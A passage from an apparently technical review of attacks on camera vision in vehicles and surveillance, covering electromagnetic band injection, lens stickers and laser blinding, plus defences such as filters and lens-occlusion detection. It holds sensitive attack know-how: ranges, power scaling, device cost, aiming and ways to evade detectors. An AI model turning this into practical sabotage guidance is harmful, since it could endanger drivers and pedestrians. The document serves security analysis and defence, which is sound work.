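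The attacks mainly made the YOLO models miss more objects. YOLOv8 found 75% of the labelled objects in the clean pictures and 56% in the attacked ones. The share of its detections that were correct rose from 74% to 81%, so it did not report more false objects.

Faster R-CNN was the most fragile detector in Jiang and colleagues' tests but the least affected in the study of rainbow bands. Model size may explain part of the difference. The rainbow study used the smallest versions of the YOLO models but a large version of Faster R-CNN, so its results are weak evidence that one type of detector is inherently more robust than another.

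### Simulated bands and how researchers checked them

Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 96 seconds to collect each picture attacked by real electromagnetic injection, while their program simulated one in about half a second by deleting rows from raw image data. Simulation therefore lets researchers test many more models and scenes, but the results apply to real attacks only if the simulated pictures affect models in the same way as real ones.

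To check this, the team ran 11 detectors on pictures from real attacks and on simulated copies with the same bands. Accuracy fell in both sets as the number of bands increased, and a statistical test showed no significant difference between the sets. This does not establish that they are equivalent. If each detector contributed one score, the test compared only 11 scores with 11 others, and detectors differ so much that it could miss a moderate error in the simulation.

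The simulated copies also matched the real pictures less closely after conversion to full colour, with a structural similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for two clean pictures. An earlier version of the paper, *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), attributes the gap to noise that real interference adds but the simulation leaves out.

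The researchers then placed between 1 and 20 simulated bands at random in pictures from public collections and tested models for five tasks:

| Task | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Object detection | YOLOv8 19%, Mask R-CNN 51%, DETR 51% |
| Instance segmentation (outlining each object) | RTMDet 10%, SOLOv2 49%, Mask R-CNN 53% |
| Image classification | Inception v3 16%, ViT 21%, ResNet-50 31% |
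| Face recognition | AdaFace 6%, ArcFace 9%, FaceNet 22% |
| Depth estimation | Depth Anything 0%, DPT 1%, BTS 1% |

Detection and segmentation are probably affected most because the model must locate an object as well as recognise it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their way of scoring depth estimates may hide some of the damage, so the result for depth is less reassuring than it looks.

These results also cast doubt on the street study's suggestion that Co-DETR resisted the attack because of its transformer design, in which the network relates all parts of a picture to one another. DETR is also a transformer, yet it lost half its accuracy here, while YOLOv8, the weakest model in the street test after fine-tuning, lost only a fifth.

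Some of the loss may come from image conversion rather than from the bands. The public collections contain finished colour pictures, so the team had to estimate the raw data with another program before deleting rows. According to the earlier version of the paper, this conversion alone typically lowers performance by 5% to 20%. If the scores without an attack were measured on the original pictures, the conversion could account for most of the smaller losses in the table.

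### Driving scenes

In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler simulation to 10,000 pictures from BDD100K. It exchanges colour values within the bands of a finished picture and does not move any rows. They checked it against 300 pictures from real attacks in Zhang and colleagues' monitor experiment and found no significant difference in the losses of 12 detectors. Those 300 pictures show everyday scenes from a general collection, so the check does not cover driving scenes in particular.

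They tested three models that detect vehicles and also mark the drivable area, the part of the road where the car may go. The table shows the average loss compared with pictures without bands:

| Task and road | 1–6 bands | 7–12 bands | 13–20 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detection, highway | 22% | 53% | 71% |
| Vehicle detection, city street | 10% | 36% | 59% |
| Drivable area, highway | 3% | 8% | 14% |
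| Drivable area, city street | 2% | 7% | 13% |

When images contained few bands, road type affected vehicle detection more than weather or time of day. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered city streets force the models to rely on finer details, which makes them harder to mislead. Another possible reason is that vehicles on a highway are often farther away and so appear smaller. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

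The drivable-area scores fell much less, but most of the road surface is easy to classify, so a model can score well overall and still make a dangerous error on one important strip. In one example, a model marked the oncoming lane as drivable after the simulated attack. In another, much of the lane ahead disappeared from the drivable area, which might make a car brake or stop. Liao and colleagues do not report how often either error occurred.

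### Training on simulated bands

Simulated pictures are easy to produce, so developers could include them in a model's training to teach it to recognise objects despite the bands. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 1,000 pictures from COCO, a general photo collection, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. Missing rows move everything below them up, so the researchers also had to correct the rectangles that label each object. For example, if ten rows are missing above an object and two within it, its rectangle moves up by about ten rows and becomes two rows shorter.

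They trained a second copy of each model on the same pictures without bands, to separate the effect of the bands from that of additional training. The scores below are mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over increasingly strict rules for how closely a detected rectangle must match the true one:

| Detector | Clean pictures, before training | Attacked pictures, before training | Attacked pictures, after training on clean ones | Attacked pictures, after training on attacked ones |
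|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Training on attacked pictures restored about a third of the lost performance for DETR and YOLOX and just over a fifth for Faster R-CNN. Training on clean pictures made DETR and YOLOX worse and helped Faster R-CNN only slightly, so the benefit came from the bands in the attacked pictures.

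The abstract of the earlier version gives a much more impressive figure, a recovery of "up to 91%" of performance. This is YOLOX's score on attacked pictures after training (0.43) divided by its original score on clean pictures (0.47), under one matching rule. Before this training, the model already scored 0.37 on attacked pictures, almost four fifths of its clean score, so training restored 0.06 of the 0.10 lost to the attack.

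Zhang and colleagues did not test the retrained models on clean pictures, so any loss of accuracy on them is unknown. This matters because a camera will operate without interference nearly all the time, and a model that learns to tolerate false colours may rely less on real ones, such as the red of a brake light. A developer would need to know the models' scores on both clean and disrupted pictures before deciding whether the training is worthwhile.

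The team also tested the models only on simulated attacks. A model might learn to cope with the simulation's clean-edged bands but not with the noise in a real attack.

### From single pictures to a moving vehicle

Nearly all these tests treat each picture separately, but a car's software follows objects over time. If a tracker drops a car only after five missed frames in a row, and each frame has an independent 30% chance of a miss, it loses the car in 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of five-frame sequences. A steady band can cover the same car in consecutive frames, which makes the misses less independent. A single-frame success rate therefore cannot predict how long an object would stay hidden.

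*Out of Sight, Out of Track* uses simulated stripes to attack trackers that pass information about each object from one frame to the next. A false entry in such a tracker could persist after the frame that caused it.

Other sensors may correct some of the camera's mistakes. Radar or lidar could detect a car that the camera misses, and the absence of an echo could show that a pedestrian reported by the camera is not there. Neither can detect the colour of a traffic light. Liao and colleagues leave tests with several sensors and with complete autonomous systems to future work.

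Jiang and colleagues came closest to a road test when they attacked a dashcam mounted in a vehicle. In the recordings, Faster R-CNN missed cars, detected a person and a train that were not there, and labelled one car as a boat. The detector did not control the vehicle, so the test does not show whether the vehicle would have braked or swerved.

Some evidence on robots comes from a study of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Zhang and colleagues list the study in their overview of earlier work. Its attack success rates range from 0.8% to 84%, so the interference can have a negligible or severe effect on these models.

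## What access each attack needs

An attacker has to touch a camera to put a sticker on its lens, and needs a clear view of the lens to blind the camera with light. Electromagnetic injection requires neither, but in most published experiments the antenna was within 10 centimetres of the camera. The table compares the attacks as researchers carried them out.

| | Dot sticker | Blinding light | Injection into a CCD camera | Injection into a CMOS camera |
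|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact | Once, to attach it | None | None | None |
| Line of sight | Not needed | Needed throughout | Not needed | Not needed |
| Distance | On the lens | Up to 2 m in tests on car cameras, potentially much more with a laser | 7 cm in the main tests, up to 60 cm in a distance test | 1.5 to 8 cm, about 30 cm with a directional antenna |
| Knowledge of the camera | Lens and exact sticker position | Little | Model, pixel timing, sensitive frequencies | Model, frame rate, sensitive frequencies |
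| Knowledge of the model | Full copy | None | None | None for random errors |
| Timing | None | Only while the target matters | To the row or pixel | None for random bands, to the row for chosen ones |
| Cost | Office printing | Under $60 | Laboratory equipment | Under $40 for the simplest device |
| Traces | The sticker | A bright spot in the recording | A false picture in the recording | Coloured bands in the recording |
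| Control over the error | One chosen wrong label, in about half the frames | Mostly loss of the picture | Chosen shapes, limited choice of colour | Position and height of bands, but rarely a specific error |

The best entries in a column sometimes come from different experiments. For example, the device that costs under $40 gives less control than the laboratory equipment that places bands at a chosen height.

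### Attaching a sticker

An attacker does most of the work on a sticker before going near the camera. The dots have to suit the classifier, the lens and the printer, but Li and colleagues made them with only an ordinary office printer and transparent film. Nobody has published how long it takes to attach a sticker, but pressing a small film onto an exposed lens should take seconds, and the attacker can then leave.

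Small errors in alignment probably matter little. In Li and colleagues' pictures, each dot had a radius of about 40 pixels. If the attacker attached the sticker 10 degrees out of alignment, a dot 80 pixels from the centre would move by 14 pixels, about a third of its radius. Larger errors are harder to rule out, because the attacker would need to see the camera's picture to check the sticker's position.

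Li and colleagues expect people who notice the sticker's blurs to mistake them for dust. This protects the sticker only until someone cleans the lens, and apparent dust is a good reason to clean it. The sticker also remains as evidence of the attack unless the attacker returns to remove it.

Many car cameras, including the one that Petit and colleagues tested, are behind the windscreen, so an attacker would have to get into the car to put a sticker on the lens. A film on the outside of the glass would need a larger pattern designed for that distance. A few centimetres in front of the lens, the light heading for different parts of the picture is more spread out, so each dot would affect a smaller part of the picture. The film might also lie in the path of the wipers, where people in front of the car could see it. Reversing and side cameras are easier to reach from outside, but they get dirty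 and need cleaning more often.

### Keeping a light on the lens

Aiming is the hardest part of a laser attack. Petit and colleagues measured a beam width of 1.5 millimetres at half a metre, and the camera's lens was about 5 millimetres wide. They tested only indoors and acknowledged that hitting a camera lens on a moving car would be much harder.

Suppose a car approaches at 50 kilometres per hour and the attacker stands 5 metres to the side of the camera's path. When the car is 50 metres away, the lens moves sideways across the attacker's line of sight at about 1.4 metres per second. At 30 frames per second, the lens moves 4.6 centimetres between frames, which is nine times its width. A person could hardly keep a narrow beam on it by hand.

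A wider beam is easier to aim, but more of its light misses the lens. Petit and colleagues mention commercial dazzlers with beams up to 12 centimetres wide. If the light is evenly spread, a 5-millimetre lens receives about 1/580 of a 12-centimetre beam, so the laser must be about 580 times as powerful to send as much light into the camera as a beam that fits inside the lens.

An attacker can also reduce relative motion by driving in front of or beside the target, which keeps the distance roughly constant. Petit and colleagues consider this more suitable for blinding than using roadside equipment, and they suggest aiming with an automatic tracking device.

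Some attacks avoid the need to track a moving camera by pointing the laser at the traffic light instead. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of printed patches that mislead traffic-light detectors, describes one with the laser up to 25 metres from the light. Because this attack alters the scene, it affects every suitable camera that looks at that light.

Daylight weakens LED attacks more than laser attacks. In tests by Petit and colleagues, room lighting of 250 lux stopped most of the LEDs from blinding the camera, and outdoor daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux. An LED that works at 2 metres also needs about 100 times the output to work at 20 metres. LEDs are therefore mainly a threat at night and at short range.

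In the slides on their traffic-light attack, Yan and colleagues describe a narrow laser beam as hard to detect. This is true for bystanders in clear air, because dust scatters only a little of the light towards them. People in the car might still notice a visible beam on the windscreen, and the recording would contain a bright spot whose position shows the direction the light came from. People can't see infrared light, but some cameras filter it out. Using a laser also carries a legal risk. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), a study of pulsed light aimed at high-dynamic-range cameras, cites a California law on pointing lasers at moving vehicles.

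### Knowledge and timing

Blinding requires the least preparation. A saturated pixel carries no information, whichever model processes the picture, so the attacker only has to switch on the light at the right moment. Making a red traffic light look green with a coloured laser stripe is much harder. According to *Fool the Stoplight*, the attacker must track the car and synchronise the laser with its camera.

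Jiang et al. and Ren et al. both assume that an attacker using electromagnetic injection knows the camera's model and may have practised on a similar one. Practice matters because the attacker normally cannot see the target's pictures to check whether a signal works.

Only some goals require the attacker to know about the vision model. Random bands cause errors in many detectors even if the attacker doesn't know how the detectors work. An attacker who injects the image of a person into a CCD camera doesn't need a copy of the detector either, since any good detector should recognise a person.

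Causing a specific error with coloured bands is far harder, because the attacker would need to get the camera's pictures, compute a pattern in real time and place the bands precisely.

### Measured distances for electromagnetic injection

Jiang and colleagues report the maximum distance at which their attack worked on each of eight CMOS cameras. It was 78 to 82 millimetres for the three open development boards and 15 to 75 millimetres, with an average of 36, for the five sealed products. An access-control terminal had the shortest range, at 15 millimetres, followed by a Pixel phone at 18. An attacker would therefore have to get very close to most of these products.

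The paper's abstract gives a range of "up to 30 cm" for the eight cameras in their original packages, but the researchers reached just over 30 centimetres on one of the open boards, using a directional antenna. If that antenna extended the range for the sealed products by the same factor, the attack would work on them from about 5 to 27 centimetres away.

Ren and colleagues moved their antenna from 0 to 60 centimetres away from a CCD camera in 5-centimetre steps. The change in brightness was greatest at 0 and decreased gradually with distance, while the injected colour stayed nearly the same. The effect was also strongest with the antenna parallel to the front of the lens and weakest at a right angle to it, so an attacker cannot leave a transmitter nearby in just any position.

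The 2026 study of optically black pixels by Zhang and colleagues had the shortest range for the power used. They transmitted 3 watts at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres from a CMOS camera. At 20 centimetres they saw no coloured stripes, and the readings of the covered pixels did not differ significantly from those without an attack. Even at 5 centimetres, the stripes were barely noticeable below 2 watts.

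These figures are all on the scale of centimetres to tens of centimetres, but they are not fixed limits, because the cameras, antennas, frequencies and power levels all differed.

### Does more power buy more range?

Researchers often say that an attacker could extend the range with a stronger amplifier. Ren and colleagues give a rule for this. If an attack works at the distance *d*₀ with the power *P*₀, the power it needs at the distance *d* is

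*P* = (*d* / *d*₀)² · *P*₀.

Doubling the distance of an electromagnetic injection attack takes four times the power. Going from 7 centimetres to 1 metre takes (100 / 7)² ≈ 204 times the power. By the same rule, matching the effect that Zhang and colleagues produced with 3 watts at 5 centimetres would take 48 watts at 20 centimetres and 1,200 watts at 1 metre. A directional antenna would need less power because it concentrates the signal.

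The rule comes from a formula for radio waves spreading freely away from an antenna. Close to the antenna, in the near field, much of the energy flows back and forth between the antenna and the space around it instead of travelling away. For a small antenna, the near field extends to roughly the wavelength divided by 2π. That is about 1.2 metres at 40 MHz, where the wavelength is 7.5 metres, and about half a metre at 100 MHz.

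Many of the experiments used frequencies in or near this range, at distances well inside the boundary. The formula fails at very short distances, since it gives infinite received power at zero distance, where Ren and colleagues began their measurements.

The error can go in either direction. Very close to a small antenna, the strongest part of the field weakens with the cube of the distance, so the power needed rises with the sixth power of the distance. Doubling the distance then takes 64 times the power instead of four. If this continued from 7 centimetres to 1 metre, the attacker would need more than 8 million times the power.

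When an antenna is longer than its distance from the camera, the field weakens more slowly than the square law predicts, because moving the antenna back slightly hardly changes the distance to its far end. The gradual decline that Ren and colleagues observed fits this pattern better than the square law. The factor of 204 is therefore only a rough guide, and no published camera experiment appears to have measured the power needed across the whole range from 7 centimetres to 1 metre.

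The square law should be more reliable at higher frequencies. Jiang and colleagues tested object detectors at 1 GHz, where the near field of a small antenna ends after about 5 centimetres.

Long-range attacks on other devices are only indirect evidence of how far a camera attack could reach. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that disrupted electric vehicle charging from 10 metres away. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes eavesdropping on audio devices by injecting a signal and listening to the response. Increasing the power about 160 times with a $415 amplifier extended the range from 6 to 30 metres. Under the square law, the range would have grown nearly thirteen times instead of five, though eavesdropping also depends on the strength of the returning signal. A strong amplifier is affordable, but how much it would help a camera attack is uncertain.

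Zhang and colleagues warn that high power can destroy the camera's circuits, and Ren and colleagues saw that too strong a signal could overexpose the picture or interrupt communication with the camera. A powerful transmitter may also disturb other electronics nearby and draw attention. Zhang and colleagues did not test longer distances, partly because of local limits on radio emissions.

A stronger transmitter also doesn't help the attacker detect when a frame begins, which Jiang and colleagues did with a probe held near the camera. With enough power, an attacker several metres away might still produce bands in random places, but would find it much harder to keep them in a chosen place.

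### The dashcam test

Jiang and colleagues also built a battery-powered device for attackers who can reach the camera in advance. It measures less than 15 by 6 centimetres and costs under $40. They stuck it to the back of a dashcam in a vehicle, switched it on by remote control and caused hiding, creating and altering errors.

The test shows that the attack doesn't require much laboratory equipment. Its reliability is less clear, because the researchers show examples but give no success rate. The device sends pulses at a set interval, but the researchers don't describe any way for it to detect the start of a frame, so an attacker could apparently choose when the bands appear but not where. The $40 figure also excludes the equipment needed to find a signal that works on that camera model.

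Jiang and colleagues suggest that someone could attach the device during a car wash or maintenance. It might not stay hidden for long, however, because the back of a dashcam normally faces the inside of the car and the device is about as long as a large phone.

They also suggest carrying the equipment past a camera in a backpack or handbag. At the ranges they measured for sealed products, the bag would almost have to touch the camera, unless it contained a good directional antenna. An attacker could conceivably get that close to an access-control terminal at a door, but not to a surveillance camera mounted three metres up a wall.

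### Why not just cover the lens?

Anyone who can hold an antenna a few centimetres from a camera can usually put tape over its lens as well. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), an earlier paper by Köhler and others on laser attacks, accepts that paint, bullets or force are simpler when the camera is within reach, but adds that the camera might film the attacker. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that swapping the camera or holding a false picture in front of it would immediately reveal the attack.

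Covering a camera's lens is obvious, because a black picture alerts an operator and software can easily test for one. A single car missing from an otherwise normal picture may go unnoticed. Being filmed is a smaller risk for the attacker, who can often approach from behind and reach around to the lens.

How much an attacker gains from electromagnetic injection depends on the type of camera. With a CCD camera, the attacker can add a QR code or a flame that looks as if it belongs in the scene, which is impossible with tape. With a CMOS camera, the usual result is a set of coloured bands across the whole picture. A person would easily notice these, but many cameras send their pictures only to software. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a less obvious effect in pictures from a Samsung phone, vertical lines that it describes as subtle to human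 observers.

Coloured bands may also pass for an ordinary fault, since phone and webcam owners have complained about similar ones for years. Tape on a lens is clear evidence of tampering, but so is a transmitter if the attacker leaves it behind.

Remote control is probably the greater advantage. A device can stay inactive for days and then disturb the camera at a chosen moment, when the attacker is no longer beside it. Tape can't do this, but a small remote-controlled lamp next to the lens could, and the attacker wouldn't need to find out which frequencies affect the camera. Unlike a lamp, however, the transmitter can work from behind the camera. If the target is a moving car, the attacker would also have to stay within range of the remote control or set a timer in advance.

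Maintenance access does little to make electromagnetic injection a realistic threat to cars, because a dishonest mechanic could sabotage the brakes or steering instead. Injection is a more realistic threat to a fixed CCD camera, because an employee could leave a transmitter beside it for weeks and would find a false but plausible picture more useful than no picture.

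## Protecting the lens and sensor against stickers and bright light

Laser light reaches the sensor through the same lens as light from the scene, so a good filter has to block the laser and still let the scene's light through. No filter can undo the effect of a sticker, so someone has to notice it and take it off. Until then, the vehicle has to rely on its other sensors.

According to Ritt and colleagues, an ideal laser filter would work at every wavelength the camera uses, weaken the laser strongly, pass harmless light, keep the colours correct and darken only the affected part of the picture. It would also block light from bright lamps and the sun, and fit into a thin film. In 2014 they concluded that no technology met all these requirements. Peng, Gemar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the techniques before their own in *Learning to See Through Flare* (2025).

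### How much attenuation helps

Engineers state attenuation in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB cuts the power of the light to a tenth. The saturated spot shrinks much less than the power does, because its radius follows the cube root of the power:

| Attenuation | Power that gets through | Radius of the spot, compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 22% |
| 36 dB | 1/4,000 | 6% |
| 45.5 dB | 1/35,000 | 3% |
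| 60 dB | 1/1,000,000 | 1% |

In Ritt's measurements, a camera lost 45% of its pixels at 358 microwatts per square centimetre. A 20 dB filter in front of the lens would reduce that to 3.6 microwatts, and judging by his other measurements, the camera would then lose about 1% of the picture or less. But an attacker can cancel out the filter's effect with a laser 100 times as powerful, and laser pointers range from a few milliwatts to more than a watt. Ritt and Eberle wrote in *Automatic Suppression of Intense Monochromatic Light in Electro-Optical Sensors* (2012) that a 20 dB filter needed improvement before it would be useful in realistic situations.

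### Fixed filters

An infrared-cut filter blocks near-infrared light and passes visible light. Petit and colleagues suggest the removable kind found in security cameras. An electromagnet moves the filter into place by day and removes it at night so the camera can see with infrared light. This timing helps an attacker, because in Petit and colleagues' checkerboard tests, infrared LEDs hardly affected the camera in a lit room but did affect it in the dark, when the filter would be removed.

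The camera could also insert the filter whenever it detects jamming. Petit and colleagues warn that an attacker might then trigger the mechanism repeatedly and possibly damage the camera.

An infrared filter cannot stop the red laser that blinded their camera, because it must let through the red light a car camera needs to recognise brake lights and traffic lights. A notch filter, which blocks one narrow band of wavelengths, can stop a visible laser with little effect on the rest of the picture. It works well in a laboratory, where the laser's wavelength is known, but an attacker can choose a different laser. A notch at 532 nanometres, the wavelength of common green pointers, does not block a red laser at 650 nanometres or a blue one at 450. Adding a notch for each would distort the colours, and Ritt and Eberle (2015), in *Automatic Laser Glare Suppression in Electro-Optical Sensors*, point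 out that lasers of any visible wavelength are on sale.

A notch filter matched to a laser's wavelength can still fail to block the laser if the light arrives at an angle. Many notch filters consist of thin layers that reflect one wavelength by interference, and the blocked wavelength becomes shorter as the angle increases. At 30 degrees, a typical 532-nanometre notch filter would block light at about 515 nanometres instead. This matters for the wide-angle cameras common on cars.

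An adjustable notch filter partly solves the problem. *Tuneable and switchable liquid crystal laser protection system* (Jull and Gleeson, 2017) describes a working device that blocks a selected wavelength between 480 and 640 nanometres. It switches on in less than 110 milliseconds, or less than 5 milliseconds in a faster mode. But the camera would first have to identify the laser's wavelength, and the 650-nanometre laser used in the early tests on car cameras is just outside the filter's range.

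### Filters that darken the whole view

A photochromic filter darkens when strong light hits it. Petit and colleagues mention vanadium-doped zinc telluride, which responds to light between 630 and 1,300 nanometres and does not affect the picture in low light.

*All-optical responsive azo-doped liquid crystal laser protection filter* (Jull and Gleeson, 2018) demonstrates a filter that darkens under laser light without electricity. A liquid crystal sits between two polarisers at right angles, which on their own would block all light. The liquid crystal rotates the light's polarisation by 90 degrees, so the light passes. Laser light bends the straight molecules of a dye mixed into the liquid crystal. The bent molecules disrupt the liquid crystal's order until it no longer rotates the polarisation, and the polarisers block the light.

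With a weak violet laser, this took a few hundred milliseconds at best. A stronger beam reduced the time to 51 milliseconds, about one and a half frames at 30 frames per second. That is fast enough to prevent some kinds of damage, but the filter has serious drawbacks for a car:

- It loses about 55% of the light even when clear.
- It works only within a range of about 10 °C. Below that range the weak laser cannot switch it, and above it the liquid crystal is disordered even without a laser, so the filter stays dark. Jull and Gleeson can shift the range by changing the mixture, but a car camera has to work in both frost and summer heat.
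- It blocks the entire view and can take about an hour to clear. A short flash could therefore blind the camera for far longer than ordinary dazzling would.

Jull and Gleeson expect the filter to protect against dazzling as well as damage, but even the weak beam in their main tests was 25 times as intense as the light at which Ritt's camera lost 45% of its pixels. Optical power limiters, materials that become less transparent at very high intensities, have the same weakness. According to Ritt and colleagues, they react only to light far stronger than dazzling requires.

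Electronically controlled filters can react to weaker light. The *FOS series model overview* (2019) from the manufacturer LC-Tec lists a liquid-crystal shutter that opens or closes in 30 microseconds and a camera filter with a range of 2 to 12 stops. Each stop halves the light, so the filter passes a quarter of it at its clearest setting and 1/4,096 at its darkest. Switching from the clearest setting to the darkest would shrink the saturated spot to a tenth of its radius but make the scene 1,024 times darker. Like a shorter exposure, such a filter protects the sensor without making a pedestrian in the shade any easier to detect. The shutter's speed also helps little if the camera has to detect the laser in its own pictures, because at 30 frames per second the next picture may be 33 milliseconds away.

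### Darkening only the laser

Ritt and Eberle's camera removes laser light while keeping most of the scene. It forms an intermediate image on an array of 1,024 by 768 tiny mirrors, each of which can tilt to send light either to the sensor or out of the camera. A grating in front of the mirrors spreads the light from each point of the scene into a small spectrum. A laser has only one wavelength, so its light lands on a few mirrors, which the camera tilts to send that light out. Other colours from the same point land on different mirrors, and a second grating recombines them before they reach the sensor.

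An additional control camera monitors the mirrors for stray laser light, so the laser's wavelength need not be known in advance. The mirrors can switch more than 22,000 times per second, but the control camera takes tens of milliseconds to detect the beam.

Ritt and Eberle (2017) tested protection against laser dazzle in *Evaluation of protection measures against laser dazzling for imaging sensors*. The average attenuation was 45.5 dB. Outdoors, a 2.7-milliwatt red laser 73 metres away blotted out a large part of the centre of the picture. With the protection on, the person operating the laser became visible, though in distorted colours. Ritt and Eberle calculated that the protection raised the structural similarity to an undisturbed picture by 33%.

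The design passes only 26% of the light, so in dim surroundings it needs about four times the exposure. Its field of view is 8.6 by 5.2 degrees, far narrower than most car cameras require. The benefit also shrinks as the dazzled area grows, because the camera has to tilt more mirrors and loses contrast. The mirrors react too slowly to block a single short pulse. White light also gets through, because the grating spreads it over many mirrors. A white LED was one of the most effective sources in the tests by Petit and colleagues.

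The 2017 paper also describes a camera whose protection has no reaction time. It splits the light into blue, green and red and sends each to its own sensor. A red laser saturates only the red sensor, and software fills in the lost detail from the other two. About 60 dB separates the channels, and structural similarity never fell below 0.82 in the tests. However, the finished picture is in black and white, and an attacker can defeat the design with several lasers of different colours. It is also unclear how well the design handles a single laser whose wavelength lies between two channels, because Ritt and Eberle left out the two lasers of this kind.

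### Spreading the beam or widening the range

A phase mask is a transparent plate whose thickness varies slightly from point to point. Placed next to the lens, it spreads a laser's focused spot over many pixels. If a laser delivers 10,000 times the light needed to saturate one pixel, and the mask spreads that light evenly over 20,000 pixels, none of them saturates. A laser 100 times as strong would saturate all 20,000. Spreading the light protects the sensor well against damage, but it can also make a powerful beam saturate a larger area.

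The mask also blurs the scene, with or without a laser. In *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024), a neural network sharpens the picture and fills in the saturated areas. That system uses a ready-made mask, whereas in *Learning to See Through Flare*, Peng and colleagues optimised the mask and the network together. They report good results in simulation for lasers up to a million times the saturation level, with restored pictures 10.1% better than those from an older mask. The paper gives the average improvement in laser suppression over the older mask as both 5 times and 100 times, so the true figure is unclear.

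The mask acts instantly, unlike any switchable filter. But the network can only estimate what was behind a saturated area. If the light hid a pedestrian, the network may fill that area with a convincing image of empty road.

A sensor with high dynamic range can saturate at a higher light level without additional optics. The sensors in Ritt and Eberle's 2017 tests had a range of 55 dB in normal mode and 80 to 100 dB in a special mode, which the researchers did not use. For sensors, 20 dB corresponds to a factor of ten in brightness, so even if the special mode extended the range only at the bright end, an attacker could offset the increase with 18 to 178 times the power.

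### Detecting a covered lens

Covering a lens removes detail, so many monitoring programs measure local contrast. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes one for surveillance cameras. It raises an alarm for a covered lens if the average difference between neighbouring pixels falls below 45% of its normal value and the overall brightness changes by 20 to 45 levels. The program excludes frames that trigger an alarm from its reference for normal values, so a lasting cover cannot gradually shift that reference.

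On 320 test sequences, the program reached an F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines the share of events it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It raised no false alarms in nine hours of other video, which is encouraging, but nine hours is too short to rule out a rate of about one false alarm every three hours.

Faint dots would not trigger this program. A dot with an opacity of 30% preserves 70% of the contrast in the scene behind it. The ovals of *The Translucent Patch* are at most 40% opaque, so they preserve at least 60%, and both attachments leave parts of the picture untouched. Ma and colleagues say that their program cannot detect subtle partial covers. An attacker could also attach the sticker while the camera is off, so that the program builds its reference from pictures that already contain the dots.

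Car makers need to know which part of a lens is dirty. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained neural networks to label every pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. They used 5,000 pictures published by the car-parts supplier Valeo. Their best network in the main comparison labelled 94.0% of the pixels correctly, compared with 87.4% for an older method that classifies small tiles. These figures come from different selections of pictures, so they are only roughly comparable.

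Coloured dots fit Beránek and colleagues' definition of "transparent", under which colours may change but lines and shapes stay intact. Only about 12% of the pixels in the collection have this label. If the test pictures had the same mix, a network that mistook every transparent pixel for a clear one and made no other error would still score 88%. A network could therefore score 94% while missing half the faint dirt. Beránek and colleagues also found inconsistent labels for the two partly transparent classes in about 1,375 pictures.

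### Finding marks that do not move

Comparing many frames is more promising for faint dots, because the scene changes behind them. The example dot from the chapter on dot stickers raises the red value at its centre from 120 to 150, which could easily be part of the scene in a single picture. If red values at that pixel normally vary by about 50 levels, their average over 100 unrelated frames varies by only about 5, so a shift of 30 stands out clearly. The dot also reduces the variation seen through it by 30%.

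Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so collecting 100 unrelated ones might take minutes of driving. The average of those frames isn't uniform, since the sky is usually at the top and the road at the bottom, so the software would have to look for round patches that differ from their surroundings, or compare the average with an older one from the same camera.

Apparently nobody has published a test of any dirt detector on a sticker designed to fool a classifier. Such a test should include an attacker who knows how the detector works. Zolfi and colleagues added terms to their search so that the sticker wouldn't affect the detection of other objects, and an attacker could add another term to keep the dirt score low.

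### Recessed lenses, cleaning and inspection

Setting the lens back in a narrow opening makes it harder to touch, but the opening has to widen with the field of view. For a lens 5 millimetres wide and set 5 millimetres deep in its housing, a 30-degree view needs an opening of about 8 millimetres, which is too narrow for most fingertips. A 120-degree view needs about 22 millimetres, which leaves plenty of room for a finger. A recess also blocks stray light from the side, but not a laser within the camera's view.

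Washing a lens removes dust but may leave an adhesive film in place. A mark that survives several washes is probably not ordinary dirt, and someone should inspect the lens. A technician can also photograph a plain grey card and compare the picture with one taken when the camera was new. Dots that are hard to see against a street would show up as coloured patches on the card. This check works only if technicians do it often enough.

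### Other cameras, radar and lidar

Cameras with overlapping views can help detect sticker and light attacks, because a sticker or a narrow beam usually affects only one camera. Petit and colleagues mention a research car with ten cameras. They also note that multiple cameras need more space and computing power, must be carefully calibrated, and must take pictures at the same moment with the same exposure. A wide beam may still hit several cameras if they are mounted close together.

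When two cameras disagree, or when cameras, radar and lidar do, the disagreement alone does not show which sensor is wrong. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) observe that sensor fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The vehicle may then drive normally with less redundancy than its designers intended, and a second fault could be dangerous. Possenti and colleagues therefore call for separate fault diagnosis. They have published software with 94 simulated faults, 41 of them for cameras, that developers can use to test diagnostic systems.

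A vehicle has to judge the camera's picture as well as check its electronics, because a dazzled camera can pass every electronic self-test. Possenti and colleagues place glare and other outside interference under ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards from systems that perform inadequately even though nothing is broken. Hazards from malfunctioning electronics fall under a separate standard, ISO 26262.

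Radar and lidar cannot read a speed limit sign or a traffic light, so a vehicle that loses its only forward camera usually cannot continue as before.

### What to do with an unreliable camera

Software can try to repair the picture, but this can make detection worse. *REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026) simulated stickers, paint and mud on a lens. With part of the view blocked, a detector found only 59% of the objects it should have found. Copying the missing area from a clean, perfectly aligned picture raised this to 97%, but a moving car rarely has such a picture. Copying from pictures of other scenes left it at 59%. When the software chose a repair method based on the type of blockage, the average per picture fell to 30%.

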